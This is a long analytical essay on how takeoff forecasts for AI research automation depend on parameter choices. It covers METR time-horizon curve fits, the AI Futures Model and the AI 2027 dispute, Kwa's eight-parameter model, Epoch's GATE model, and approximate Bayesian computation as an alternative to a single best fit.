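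The evidence favours something between the two. Researchers who retrained older language models with and without particular innovations could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. According to Tadepalli's summary of their work, changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of about 2,700, and improvements that help equally at every scale contributed only about 2.6. The lowest of the four efficiency estimates comes from this breakdown.

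In the two-setting example, the second rule would make the choice between A and B matter much less. Software efficiency might still explode in setting B, but with a fixed stock of compute, the AI would soon stop becoming more capable. The number of AI workers might also stop growing if running AI models has the same limit as training them.

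## How far apart are the forecasts of equally good fits to the AI record?

The exponents in a takeoff simulator are hard to estimate because software, labour and compute have grown together so steadily. Time horizons look more promising because METR measures them directly and they have grown by several orders of magnitude since 2019. A forecaster could fit a curve to them instead of modelling the feedback loop, but the date at which the curve crosses some threshold depends heavily on its shape, which the measurements so far do not determine.

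### Four curves through the same results

METR finds the trend in two steps. For each AI, it fits a curve for how the chance of success falls as tasks take humans longer. The usual horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. METR then fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons against release dates, and the slope gives the doubling time.

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026) combines the two steps using a method from educational testing. A student's raw exam score depends on which questions the exam happened to contain, so examiners estimate every student's ability and every question's difficulty together. In the reanalysis, the AIs are the students and METR's tasks are the questions. The chance of success is

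P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the AI's ability, b is the task's difficulty and a measures how sharply the task separates strong AIs from weak ones. Difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time a human needs, plus a random amount for each task, because tasks of the same length are not equally hard.

The reanalysis tries four curves for ability over time. A straight line means exponential growth in the horizon, a quadratic and a power law can both bend upwards, and an S-shaped curve levels off. Because the reanalysis is Bayesian, it gives a probability distribution for the date each curve crosses a threshold. The table gives average dates for two 50% horizons, the longer of which is one guess at what an Automated Coder would need.

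| Curve | Horizon of 1 month | Horizon of 125 years | 95% range for 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never | – |

Going from one month to 125 years takes about ten and a half doublings. Each doubling takes 4.3 months on the linear curve and an average of 2.4 months on the quadratic.

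The reanalysis scores each fit by calculating how probable each result is under a model fitted to the other results, then adding up the logarithms of these probabilities. The four totals differ by at most about six points. A six-point difference would favour the best curve over the worst by about 400 to 1 (e⁶) if every attempt were independent evidence about the curve. But many attempts involve the same tasks and the same AIs, so these odds have the same weakness as the formal weights in hydrology. The reanalysis treats the four fits as equally good, which seems reasonable.

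The 95% ranges for the linear and quadratic curves would mislead anyone who fitted only one of them, because each excludes the other curve's average date. Each range allows for errors in the parameters but assumes that the curve's shape is right. The ranges are also too narrow because the reanalysis treats the human times as exact. A statistician who works with METR commented that only about five of the 30 longest tasks had times from people who had completed them. The rest were estimates, and by one account only about 60% of such estimates fall within a factor of three of a measured time.

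The reanalysis also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. The data hardly changed the prior probabilities for that date and so contain almost no information about it.

### Older data and stricter success rates

Thomas Kwa, a main author of METR's original time-horizon paper, objected that the reanalysis left out older AIs. METR's records go back to GPT-2 in 2019, and Kwa expected only the linear curve and a slightly upward-bending power law to fit the whole period well.

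The reanalysis's author then added the older data and refitted all four curves. The scores were even closer, within about three points of each other. However, growth sped up around the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, and no single smooth curve follows that change well. The refit answers Kwa's point about which curve fits best, but near-equal scores are less impressive when all four curves miss the same change. The author prefers to leave the older data out.

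That choice also affects forecasts. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted the longest horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Cotra guessed 24 because growth might have sped up, and gave a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released a few weeks later, was already about 12 hours.

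The forecasts also depend on how the 80% horizon is defined. The reanalysis distinguishes a typical horizon, for a task of average difficulty for its length, from a marginal one, for a task picked at random. The marginal horizon is about a tenth as long, because unusually hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it. In Kwa's comparison for one recent AI, probably Claude Opus 4.5, the typical horizon was about 110 minutes, the marginal one about 5 minutes, and METR's own estimate 42 minutes. Using the marginal horizon delays the forecast date of a 125-year horizon by 20 months on the linear curve but only 10 months on the quadratic.

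The reanalysis first argued that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long because METR measured the typical kind. Kwa replied that METR's method is closer to the marginal kind, and the author withdrew the claim that it measures the typical kind. Another Bayesian model, by the statistician who works with METR, gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent AIs. The level of the 80% horizon is therefore uncertain too.

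### Scoring the curves on a year of new data

The reanalysis included AIs up to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, so horizons measured since then are a fair test. METR published new results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent AIs such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

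We can compare the curves by starting them all at five hours in December 2025, roughly METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, and letting each grow at the pace implied by the table. By November 2026, the linear curve reaches about 30 hours, the power law 45 and the quadratic 50. The power law and the quadratic have then passed the length of a working week, about 40 hours, but the linear curve has not.

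This doesn't favour any of the three, because the uncertainty in a single horizon estimate is much wider than the gap between 30 and 50 hours. METR's 95% range for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and its range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. By November 2027 the linear and quadratic curves would differ by a factor of about five, which might be enough to tell them apart. But measuring long horizons is getting harder. METR acknowledged in January 2026 that even its enlarged set of tasks contained relatively few that the newest AIs could not do. The November update added much longer tasks, but timing people on them is expensive.

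The table's dates also look late. A time horizon that starts at five hours and doubles every 4.3 months reaches the 167 hours that METR counts as a working month in about October 2027, nearly a year before the linear curve does. The reanalysis may have counted a month as 730 hours of clock time, or its curve may run below the best AIs. Correcting either would make all the dates earlier, but the different curve shapes would still give different dates.

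The saturating curve is the easiest of the four to rule out, because it levels off below a month. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will pass a month between mid-2027 and early 2028, depending on how the reanalysis defined a month. Until then, a curve that levels off at two or three weeks remains possible.

All of these scores come from benchmark tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. Curves fitted to OpenAI's internal record would give later dates, but that record covers only four months.

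### The doubling difficulty growth factor

The AI Futures Model uses the same horizons to set the effective compute that an Automated Coder needs. It assumes that the next doubling of the horizon takes some amount of growth in effective compute, τ, measured in powers of ten. The doubling after that takes dτ, the next d²τ, and so on. The multiplier d is the doubling difficulty growth factor. If d is 1, every doubling is equally hard and the horizon grows exponentially with each power of ten. If d is below 1, each doubling is easier than the last, and infinitely many doublings take a finite amount:

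τ + dτ + d²τ + … = τ / (1 − d)

The horizon therefore becomes infinite at that point. Eli Lifland, one of the model's makers, chose a median estimate of 0.92. At that value, reaching an infinite horizon takes 12.5 times as much growth as the next doubling.

A simplified example shows how weakly the record constrains d. Suppose effective compute grows at a steady rate and the horizon has doubled six times in the past 26 months. For each of three values of d, we choose τ so that the six doublings take 26 months. We then calculate how long another 16 doublings will take, which would raise the horizon from five hours to about 160 working years.

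| d | Largest gap from exponential growth in the past | Next doubling | Next 16 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 29% | 3.2 months | 2.4 years |
| 1 | – | 4.3 months | 5.7 years |
| 1.05 | 16% | 5.1 months | 10 years |

METR's error bars have usually been about a factor of two in each direction, so gaps of 16% and 29% would be very hard to detect, yet the forecasts range from 2.4 to 10 years. If someone refitted this model after each new measurement, a few lucky or unlucky results could move them from one row to another, changing the forecast by years with barely any change in the fit. Similarly, in World3, a modest improvement in fit came with a nearly sixfold increase in the pollution delay.

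The full model is just as sensitive. In a February 2026 note, Kwa pointed out that changing d alone could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. This was one reason METR's eight-parameter model doesn't use time horizons. Kwa suspects that the horizon is too poorly defined to determine d, and that direct measures of how much AI speeds up work would give tighter ranges.

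Daniel Kokotajlo, who also works on the AI Futures Model, made a similar comparison in December 2025. With Kokotajlo's preferred settings, in which doublings get easier, the forecast for the Automated Coder was 2029. With purely exponential growth and everything else unchanged, it was 2034. Exponential growth at the faster pace seen since 2024, with a doubling time of about four months, brought the forecast back to 2030. A faster present trend can therefore offset most of the delay caused by removing the acceleration.

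Kokotajlo also doubted that everything else should stay unchanged when someone switches to an exponential, because they are then interpreting horizons differently and might choose a different horizon for the Automated Coder. The speed-up since 2024 could be the start of faster-than-exponential growth, but Kokotajlo leaned towards a temporary boost from companies rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning, because other benchmarks had also sped up, including some that nobody expects to grow faster than exponentially.

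Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that disagreement about this acceleration can lead to vastly different predictions. This was one of their reasons for adding coding uplift as another way to set the requirement.

### The argument over AI 2027

The acceleration had already caused a dispute in 2025. That April, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates coding in early 2027 and superintelligence soon follows. Its supporting timelines model forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task a leading company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. In June, a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique.

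One version of the model extended METR's trend. In its faster-than-exponential case, the first doubling took 4.5 months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before. By the formula above, the horizon becomes infinite after 4.5/0.1, or 45 months, whatever its starting length. titotal pointed out that starting from a nanosecond instead of 15 minutes would not change that date. The model included uncertainty in many parameters, but the 10% figure and the starting horizon were fixed.

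titotal then fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points. Each had three adjustable parameters, and the difference in fit was negligible. One curve became infinite by 2030, while the other had reached a horizon of only a few months. titotal also drew six curves, each of which fitted the data if one accepted a plausible reason for ignoring certain points. They put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never. titotal endorsed none of them, and argued that a model with six or more parameters was far too complicated for so few points.

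The code also had faults. When titotal ran the model backwards, it implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, whereas one of the model's makers had put the contribution of AI tools at only 3% to 30%.

In a detailed reply that December, the makers agreed that many curves fit the record, and they traced the backward run to a bug that had made the forecast about nine months too early. Correcting everything that titotal and another critic had found, and making a few smaller changes, moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The makers still thought an imperfect model combined with judgement was better than judgement alone.

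On the nanosecond, they replied that nobody should change the starting horizon by itself. If doublings get easier as AIs improve, a much weaker AI should also have a longer doubling time, so the whole curve should shift later. This is a good reply, but it means the two parameters have to change together.

They also defended faster-than-exponential growth and thought they should have given it more weight. Their main argument was that an AI better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so if effective compute can reach that level, the horizon must eventually grow faster than exponentially. They added that longer tasks depend more on general skills, such as planning and correcting mistakes, which carry over from one long task to another. titotal had replied to an earlier version that AIs have fewer examples of long tasks to learn from, and that it is strange to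 extrapolate to a task lasting a thousand years.

The first argument may be right about the eventual shape of the curve, but a forecast for the next few years depends on when the acceleration begins. Lifland's own estimates of how hard successive doublings would be suggested that the formula puts the acceleration too early. The record can't show whether it does, as the reanalysis later found with its infinite curve.

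At the end of December 2025, the makers replaced the model with the AI Futures Model. At median settings, the forecast date for a superhuman coder had been January 2027 or September 2028, depending on whether growth accelerated. It moved to December 2031, about three to five years later.

They broke down the five-year version of this delay, and almost all of it came from changes to the equations and assumptions rather than from new horizon data. About two years came from lowering the estimate of how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated. The old model had ignored the growing difficulty of software improvements and had set the speed-up from intermediate AIs too high, partly because of the bug. Assuming slower growth in compute and staff added a year, and counting the compute that experiments need added another. New parameter estimates added the last year, but only about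 0.6 years of that was because 80% horizons had grown more slowly than the old settings predicted.

The forecasts soon moved back toward earlier dates. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shortened its estimates of the present doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. New measurements supported that change. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the 80% horizon that an Automated Coder needs from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This removes about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months, but no AI had a horizon near either value, so the horizon record could not show which was better. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

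By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expected an AI able to replace a company's human researchers to arrive sometime in 2027 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). They based this change instead on METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI.

### Picking one parameter set

The forecasters in these disputes had a record to fit, but the choice of a single parameter set can be even more arbitrary when the targets come from a scenario. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies how long two rival powers could keep an agreement to pause frontier AI. The answer depends partly on how soon the trailing country could catch up if it secretly kept developing AI. It advances through its own research and by copying the leader, and it has less to copy as the gap closes.

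Gan fits this part of the model to figures from an AI Futures Project scenario in which the follower is four to eight months behind and would need about 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. A simplified version with constant research speeds gives the share of the follower's initial progress that comes from copying. Dividing the lead by the remaining share gives the time the follower would need to catch a stopped leader without copying.

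| Lead | Share from copying | Catch-up time with copying | Catch-up time without copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 94% | 12 months | 67 months |
| 6 months | 80% | 12 months | 30 months |
| 8 months | 58% | 12 months | 19 months |

All three rows match the scenario, but they imply very different values for better security at AI companies. The reason is the same as in the two-decay example, where the data predicted the total signal well but not what would be left after removing one substance. Gan's main calibration uses the middle row, and in the paper's central example cooperation can last through month 18.9, a more precise figure than the inputs support. The choice of row is arbitrary, but Gan is open about this, giving the other two shares, stating that nobody has measured the share directly and describing the calibration as illustrative.

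### Drawing parameters independently

Running a simulator with many random parameter sets avoids relying on a single choice, but it can create another problem. METR's eight-parameter model draws each basic parameter independently from its own range. The difficulty exponent β, for example, can be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.

Past growth would narrow that range considerably. Suppose software had been growing fivefold a year for some time, with labour doubling and compute growing 2.6-fold, the rates the model assumes at the start of its forecast. The steady-growth equation would then require β to be between 0.43 and 0.57 for any labour and compute exponents within METR's ranges. If METR's distribution for β is symmetric, about three quarters of the draws fall outside those limits.

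Those draws imply a sudden break in the trend. With β at 0.9 and the other exponents in the middle of their ranges, software growth would immediately start slowing from fivefold a year towards about 2.4-fold, even with labour and compute growing as before. A high β is also one of the two factors that delay the model's forecast most, so many of the latest forecast dates may come from parameter sets that conflict with the recent past.

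Gutenkunst and colleagues found the same problem with separately measured reaction rates. Nobody knows exactly how fast research labour grew, so the true limits on β are wider than 0.43 to 0.57. Kwa also built the model in about 15 hours, as a simple check on a larger one. The AI Futures Model does link some of its parameters, such as those for how quickly AIs improve at coding and at research taste. But its makers chose those links by judgement, and a wrong link can exclude good parameter sets, whereas independent draws let in bad ones.

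## Which conclusions about AI takeoff survive a change of parameters?

Changing one uncertain parameter can move a takeoff simulator's forecast by decades, but some conclusions may hold at almost every plausible setting. Kwa's eight-parameter model can help identify them, because it drops most of the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters and still gives an early date. Kwa took this as evidence that the larger model's conclusions are fairly robust to simplification.

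### From 33 parameters to eight

Kwa left out time horizons, and with them the doubling difficulty growth factor. The model also has no separate research taste, which takes about six parameters in the AI Futures Model. As METR's note sets out, this leaves the research law with its exponents α, ζ and β, and a curve for the share of research tasks that AI can do:

f = 1 / (1 + (E½/E)^v)

Here E is effective compute, E½ is the level at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation rises with E. Humans work only on the tasks AI can't do, so their labour is multiplied by 1/(1 − f), where f is the fraction of tasks automated. The multiplier is 2 at 50% automation and 100 at 99%.

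Most of the simplifications in Kwa's model make its dates later. The model assumes that AI never automates every task, that time horizons don't speed up progress, and that extra work on one task can't make up for too little on another. The exception is the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, which Kwa sets to 1. This gives slightly earlier dates than the AI Futures Model's value does.

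| Quantity | Assumed range |
|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | Fivefold a year |
| Share of tasks automated in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| 1/v (slowness of automation) | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| α + ζ (returns to labour and compute together) | 0.8 to 1 |
| α/(α + ζ) (labour's share) | 12% to 35% |
| β (growing difficulty) | 0.3 to 1 |

The median run reaches 99% automation of AI research in 2032. When Kwa varied one parameter at a time and drew the others at random, high values of β and 1/v delayed that date most. The other parameters had modest effects.

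A rough calculation shows why the dates don't spread out more. Suppose AI can do 37.5% of the tasks today, and effective compute keeps growing 13-fold a year (5 × 2.6). This ignores the later slowdown in compute growth and the speedup from automation, which would shift the dates in opposite directions.

| 1/v | Growth in effective compute needed for 99% | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2,100-fold | 3.0 years |
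| 2.85 | 2.1 million-fold | 5.7 years |
| 4.2 | 2.1 billion-fold | 8.4 years |

Growth this fast turns a millionfold disagreement about the requirement into a disagreement of about five years.

### Superhuman researchers before 2036?

Kwa suggested that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless AI progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. In the eight-parameter model, a β of 0.9 moves the median date only to 2034. Setting 1/v above about 3.6 can move it into 2036. Kwa thought that later dates would need high values of both β and 1/v.

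But 3.6 is inside the model's range. If the distribution is symmetric, about 10% of draws exceed it, or about 16% under the narrower range of 2.1 to 4.2 that another researcher, David Rein, preferred. These dates are also medians, so at any setting half the runs finish later. In August 2026, Halstead gave an 80% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2035, which leaves 20% for later dates. However, an Automated Coder is an easier milestone than a superhuman researcher, and the forecast assumed no deliberate slowdown.

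The exception for hitting a wall is also broad. Kwa means something like growth in compute and staff slowing around 2030, no breakthroughs in architecture, and companies finding nothing new worth spending their resources on, none of which would be very strange. If effective compute grew threefold a year instead of 13-fold, the case in the middle row of the table would take 13 years. The claim is therefore fairly robust to changes in the parameters but not to changes in the growth of the inputs, which the modeller supplies.

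The claim partly holds when the equations change, which is a harder test than changing the parameters. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model originally put human-level AI around 2040. With newer data on compute and software it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s, and GATE's median settings give 2034. But both assume, as Kwa's model does, that enough effective compute eventually automates research, so we can't learn from their agreement whether something else is missing.

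### Three anchors and one date

By August 2026, a forecaster using the AI Futures Model could set the effective compute that an Automated Coder needs by extrapolating one of three measures: time horizons, coding uplift or the leading AI company's revenue. For the third, Lifland and colleagues assumed that revenue grows exponentially with the Epoch Capabilities Index, because it had risen tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The forecaster then guessed how much a company would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder.

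They also described a simple version of the uplift method. It assumes that uplift minus 1, the part of engineers' speed that comes from AI, doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. Changing one estimate at a time to other figures that Lifland and colleagues mention gives different dates.

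| Changed estimate | Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift today 1.04, the low end of a METR study | April 2030 |
| Uplift today 4, from a survey of Anthropic staff | September 2027 |
| Doubling time 3.6 months | November 2027 |
| Uplift of 32 needed | September 2028 |

This range is much narrower than the 2028 to 2049 range from changing the doubling difficulty growth factor, even though the estimates of present uplift differ enormously.

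In the full simulator, all three anchors gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date. This struck him and made him somewhat more confident, because he had guessed the parameters without working out what they implied. A fourth method gave a similar date. Events had moved at about 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*, which would put the Automated Coder in mid-2027. His final median was November 2027.

The agreement is some reassurance that the forecast doesn't depend heavily on the doubling difficulty growth factor. But the anchors are far from independent. Kokotajlo set the parameters for all of them, including three thresholds that no AI has reached. Each anchor also feeds into the same simulator, with the same assumptions about future compute and staff. If effective compute grows more slowly than assumed, all three dates move later.

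Suppose each anchor's date has a standard error of two years. Averaging three independent dates would cut the standard error to 1.2 years. If shared assumptions give the errors a correlation of 0.8, the average still has a standard error of 1.9 years. The three dates will also tend to lie close together, whether they are right or wrong.

The AI Futures Project acknowledged that its forecasters might have been subconsciously biased towards parameter values that confirmed their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing values, but Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model before he set his uplift parameters.

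Forecasters with the same three methods available also reached very different dates. Halstead's final median was January 2029, and Lifland's was January 2030, more than two years after Kokotajlo's. Some of the gap between Lifland and Kokotajlo comes from outside the simulator, because Lifland moved his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes and data shortages.

### Less than three months later

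Soon after the August forecasts, the pace of progress at Anthropic turned out to have doubled. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, which Lifland and colleagues converted into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. The three anchors had agreed with each other, but all of them had put a low probability on a speed-up that large by November. Even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three, had given it less than a 4% chance.

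Lifland and colleagues then kept only the runs that matched the 1.7-fold figure. Their median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that makes human AI researchers obsolete, was February 2027. The median moved later when they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, because that ruled out many of the fastest-growing runs. Several simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

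These dates depend on how well anyone can measure the speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. If AI accounts for 80% of an acceleration of 1.4, it contributes only about 1.3. Outsiders can't easily check which figure is best, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

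Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that compute for experiments may explain more of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but not faster growth in the compute Anthropic uses for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute. In one published model, doubling the usual growth rate of experiment compute would speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.24. That would leave a factor of about 1.6 to explain if the total speedup is 2, and about 1.13 if it is 1.4.

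Tadepalli also doubts reports of very high uplift at Anthropic, where informal staff polls reached 12-fold in October. Even a sevenfold speed-up would imply that the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers about such trades, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of staff or 30% of compute rather than go back to an older AI. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a labour speed-up of about 1.3-fold.

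### How fast would takeoff be?

The date of automation and the speed of takeoff depend on different parameters. Labour's share of research, α/(α + ζ), hardly affects the date in Kwa's model, because labour and compute both grow quickly before full automation. But it determines whether growth speeds up or slows down once AI supplies the labour and compute stops growing, as in the comparison of settings A and B. A forecaster who knew the exact date of automation could therefore still know very little about labour's share.

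The AI Futures Model addressed one version of this question in December 2025. The scenario assumes that AI has fully automated AI research, and it holds coding and compute fixed so that only research taste improves. Progress accelerates if successive doublings of research speed take less and less time. Whether they do depends on how much better the best human researchers' taste is than the median researcher's, how quickly AI taste improves, and how quickly ideas become harder to find.

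With Lifland's median settings, each doubling took 20% longer than the one before. But doublings became faster in 38% of runs, and in 17% of runs they sped up at least as sharply as in the model behind *AI 2027*, where each took about 0.7 times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes three months, a thousandfold increase (ten doublings) takes about six and a half years at the median settings and about ten months at the *AI 2027* rate.

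| Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 6.5 years |
| 1 | 2.5 years |
| 0.7 | 10 months |

In the full simulator, growing compute and better coding also speed up progress, so slow takeoffs are not quite this slow. Takeoff times still varied widely, with about 26% of runs going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year and 57% taking at least three years. Lifland judged that the model left out the automation of chip production and the wider economy, so he lowered the 57% to 40%.

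Later changes also came mainly from the modellers' judgement. In August 2026 they added a delay for training a new AI before a software improvement takes effect, which slowed takeoff. Halstead then corrected the results by hand. He randomly chose a maximum takeoff length of two, five or ten years, or no maximum, and added a 25% chance of a six-month minimum. Corrections this large would hardly be needed if data constrained takeoff speed.

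In the AI Futures Model, runs that reach a superhuman coder early also tend to have fast takeoffs. Of the runs that got there in 2027, 35% sped up more sharply than *AI 2027*, compared with 17% of all runs. This is partly because some parameters affect both stages, and partly because the model's makers built in a correlation between progress in coding and progress in taste. Kokotajlo wasn't sure the pattern was right, since companies would have far more compute by the time a later takeoff began, which might make it faster.

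Direct measurements of the feedback loop are better evidence about speed than a date is. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three steps: more capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. From METR's findings, Davidson concluded that the first step was much stronger than he had thought and the third a bit stronger, while his view of the second changed only slightly. Progress at Anthropic doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the most extreme bottleneck. But a shortage of compute could still cap progress at several times today's pace, and no company has yet reached the point where such a cap would show.

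Davidson therefore updated strongly towards earlier automation and moderately towards an intelligence explosion, but thinks an explosion could still go either way. It seems right to update more on automation, because the report measured how much AI speeds up research while people and growing stocks of compute are still involved, and an explosion depends on what happens without them.

### Does GATE make growth surges too easy?

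Epoch AI's GATE model seems to give a more robust result about the economy. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that world output in the model can grow by over 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year, which they call explosive, requires AI to automate 50% to 70% of tasks. They had expected the remaining human tasks to hold growth back much more.

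A simplified version of the economics shows why they don't. Suppose AI does a share f of all tasks in unlimited quantity, and people move to the others. If we ignore capital, output can rise by at most a factor of

(1 − f)^(1/ρ − 1)

A lower ρ again means weaker substitution, this time between tasks. At GATE's default of −0.65, automating 30% of tasks can raise output up to 2.5-fold, or about 20% a year if the rise takes five years. In the strictest case, where nothing can make up for a missing task, output can rise at most 1.4-fold, or about 7% a year over the same period. Growth still accelerates in that case, but the size of the acceleration depends on ρ and on how quickly automation arrives.

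Potlogea and Ho also tested three complications. Developers might capture only part of the value of their research, investors might doubt that full automation is possible, and displaced workers might be unable to change tasks. With all three included, growth was still 12% a year at 40% automation and became explosive around full automation.

But the default model also implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 50 times the $500 billion commitment to OpenAI's Stargate project. It predicts 23% growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. Adding the first two complications cuts the initial investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, still far above the real figure. A hydrologist who set limits of acceptability around today's investment would reject all of these runs.

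This matters for the growth result because huge investment helps drive it. Potlogea and Ho suggest that the world may be investing too little. That is possible, since GATE calculates what a planner should do, not what companies will do. They also accept that the model may be wrong in ways investors can see. We can't tell from the gap alone which explanation is right.

In comments that Epoch AI published, one reviewer made the opposite criticism, that GATE's assumptions effectively ignore superhuman performance. The reviewer found GATE's 95th-percentile scenario much less aggressive than their own median, and suspected that no change of parameters could compensate. Potlogea and Ho partly confirm this, noting that a software explosion can occur in GATE only if the whole economy grows at absurd rates, such as more than 1,000% a year.

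They treat criticism from both sides as a reason to take the model's results seriously. This is weak support, because both groups could be right about different omissions. Sceptics want the model to include slower adoption, robotics and market power, while the reviewer wants it to include AI self-improvement that doesn't depend on the wider economy. Including all of these could move the forecast a long way in either direction.

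### Disagreements that no parameter can express

Some forecasters expect much later dates because they reject part of the structure. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median forecast of 2040 for full automation. In a November discussion recorded in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gave around a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%.

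They disagree mainly about whether AIs can keep improving themselves through many orders of magnitude with a fixed stock of compute and roughly fixed real-world data. Erdil doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence that they can. If a simulator includes data only as part of software progress, no choice of β or v can represent a shortage of data from outside AI research. Lifland acknowledged in August that the AI Futures Model makes this simplification, and he lengthened his forecast to allow for it.

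Tadepalli makes a similar objection to the November update. The AI Futures Model treats the step from a Superhuman AI Researcher to an AI that beats top experts at almost every cognitive task as more of the same kind of progress. People who expect later dates often think this step needs data and experience from other fields, which automated AI research may not supply. Measurements at Anthropic cover only the automation of AI research, so they can't settle that dispute even if METR's estimates are exactly right.

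Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed on two conclusions that don't depend on whose model is right: that a 20% chance was already high enough for governments to need a workable plan, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if such a plan might require a global treaty.

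## What can replace a single best fit?

Instead of relying on a single best fit, modelers can try many parameter sets and keep those that reproduce the past, as hydrologists do with GLUE. Statisticians have built several methods on the same idea. The methods differ in how many simulator runs they need and what happens when the simulator is wrong.

### Approximate Bayesian computation

In Bayesian inference, a modeller starts with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what they believe about the parameters before seeing the data. They then update it to a posterior. The update requires the probability of the data under each parameter set, and for many simulators nobody can write that down. Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) gets round this by running the simulator instead. Sunnåker, Busetto and colleagues (2013), in *Approximate Bayesian Computation*, trace the idea to a thought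 experiment that the statistician Donald Rubin described in 1984. Its basic form has five steps:

1. Draw a parameter set at random from the prior.
2. Run the simulator with it.
3. Reduce the simulated data and the real data to a few summary statistics, such as an average growth rate.
4. Keep the parameter set if the two summaries differ by less than a chosen tolerance.
5. Repeat until enough sets have survived. The survivors are roughly a sample from the posterior.

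The law of software research used for settings A and B is simple enough to try this on:

S′/S = k · L^α · C^ζ · S^(−β)

Labour again doubles each year, compute grows 2.6-fold and software efficiency fivefold. Under the prior, each exponent is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The summary statistic is the steady yearly growth a parameter set produces, e^((0.693α + 0.956ζ)/β), and we accept sets that give fourfold to sixfold growth. We then run each accepted set forward with AI doing all the labour and compute fixed, starting from fivefold growth. The table shows settings A and B and four other draws.

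| Draw | α (labour) | ζ (compute) | β (difficulty) | Past yearly growth | Software two years after the handover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.50 | 5.0-fold | 9.5-fold |
| B | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.42 | 5.0-fold | 3,800-fold |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 2.5-fold | rejected |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.20 | 17-fold | rejected |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 4.5-fold | 11-fold |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.42 | 5.7-fold | 41-fold |

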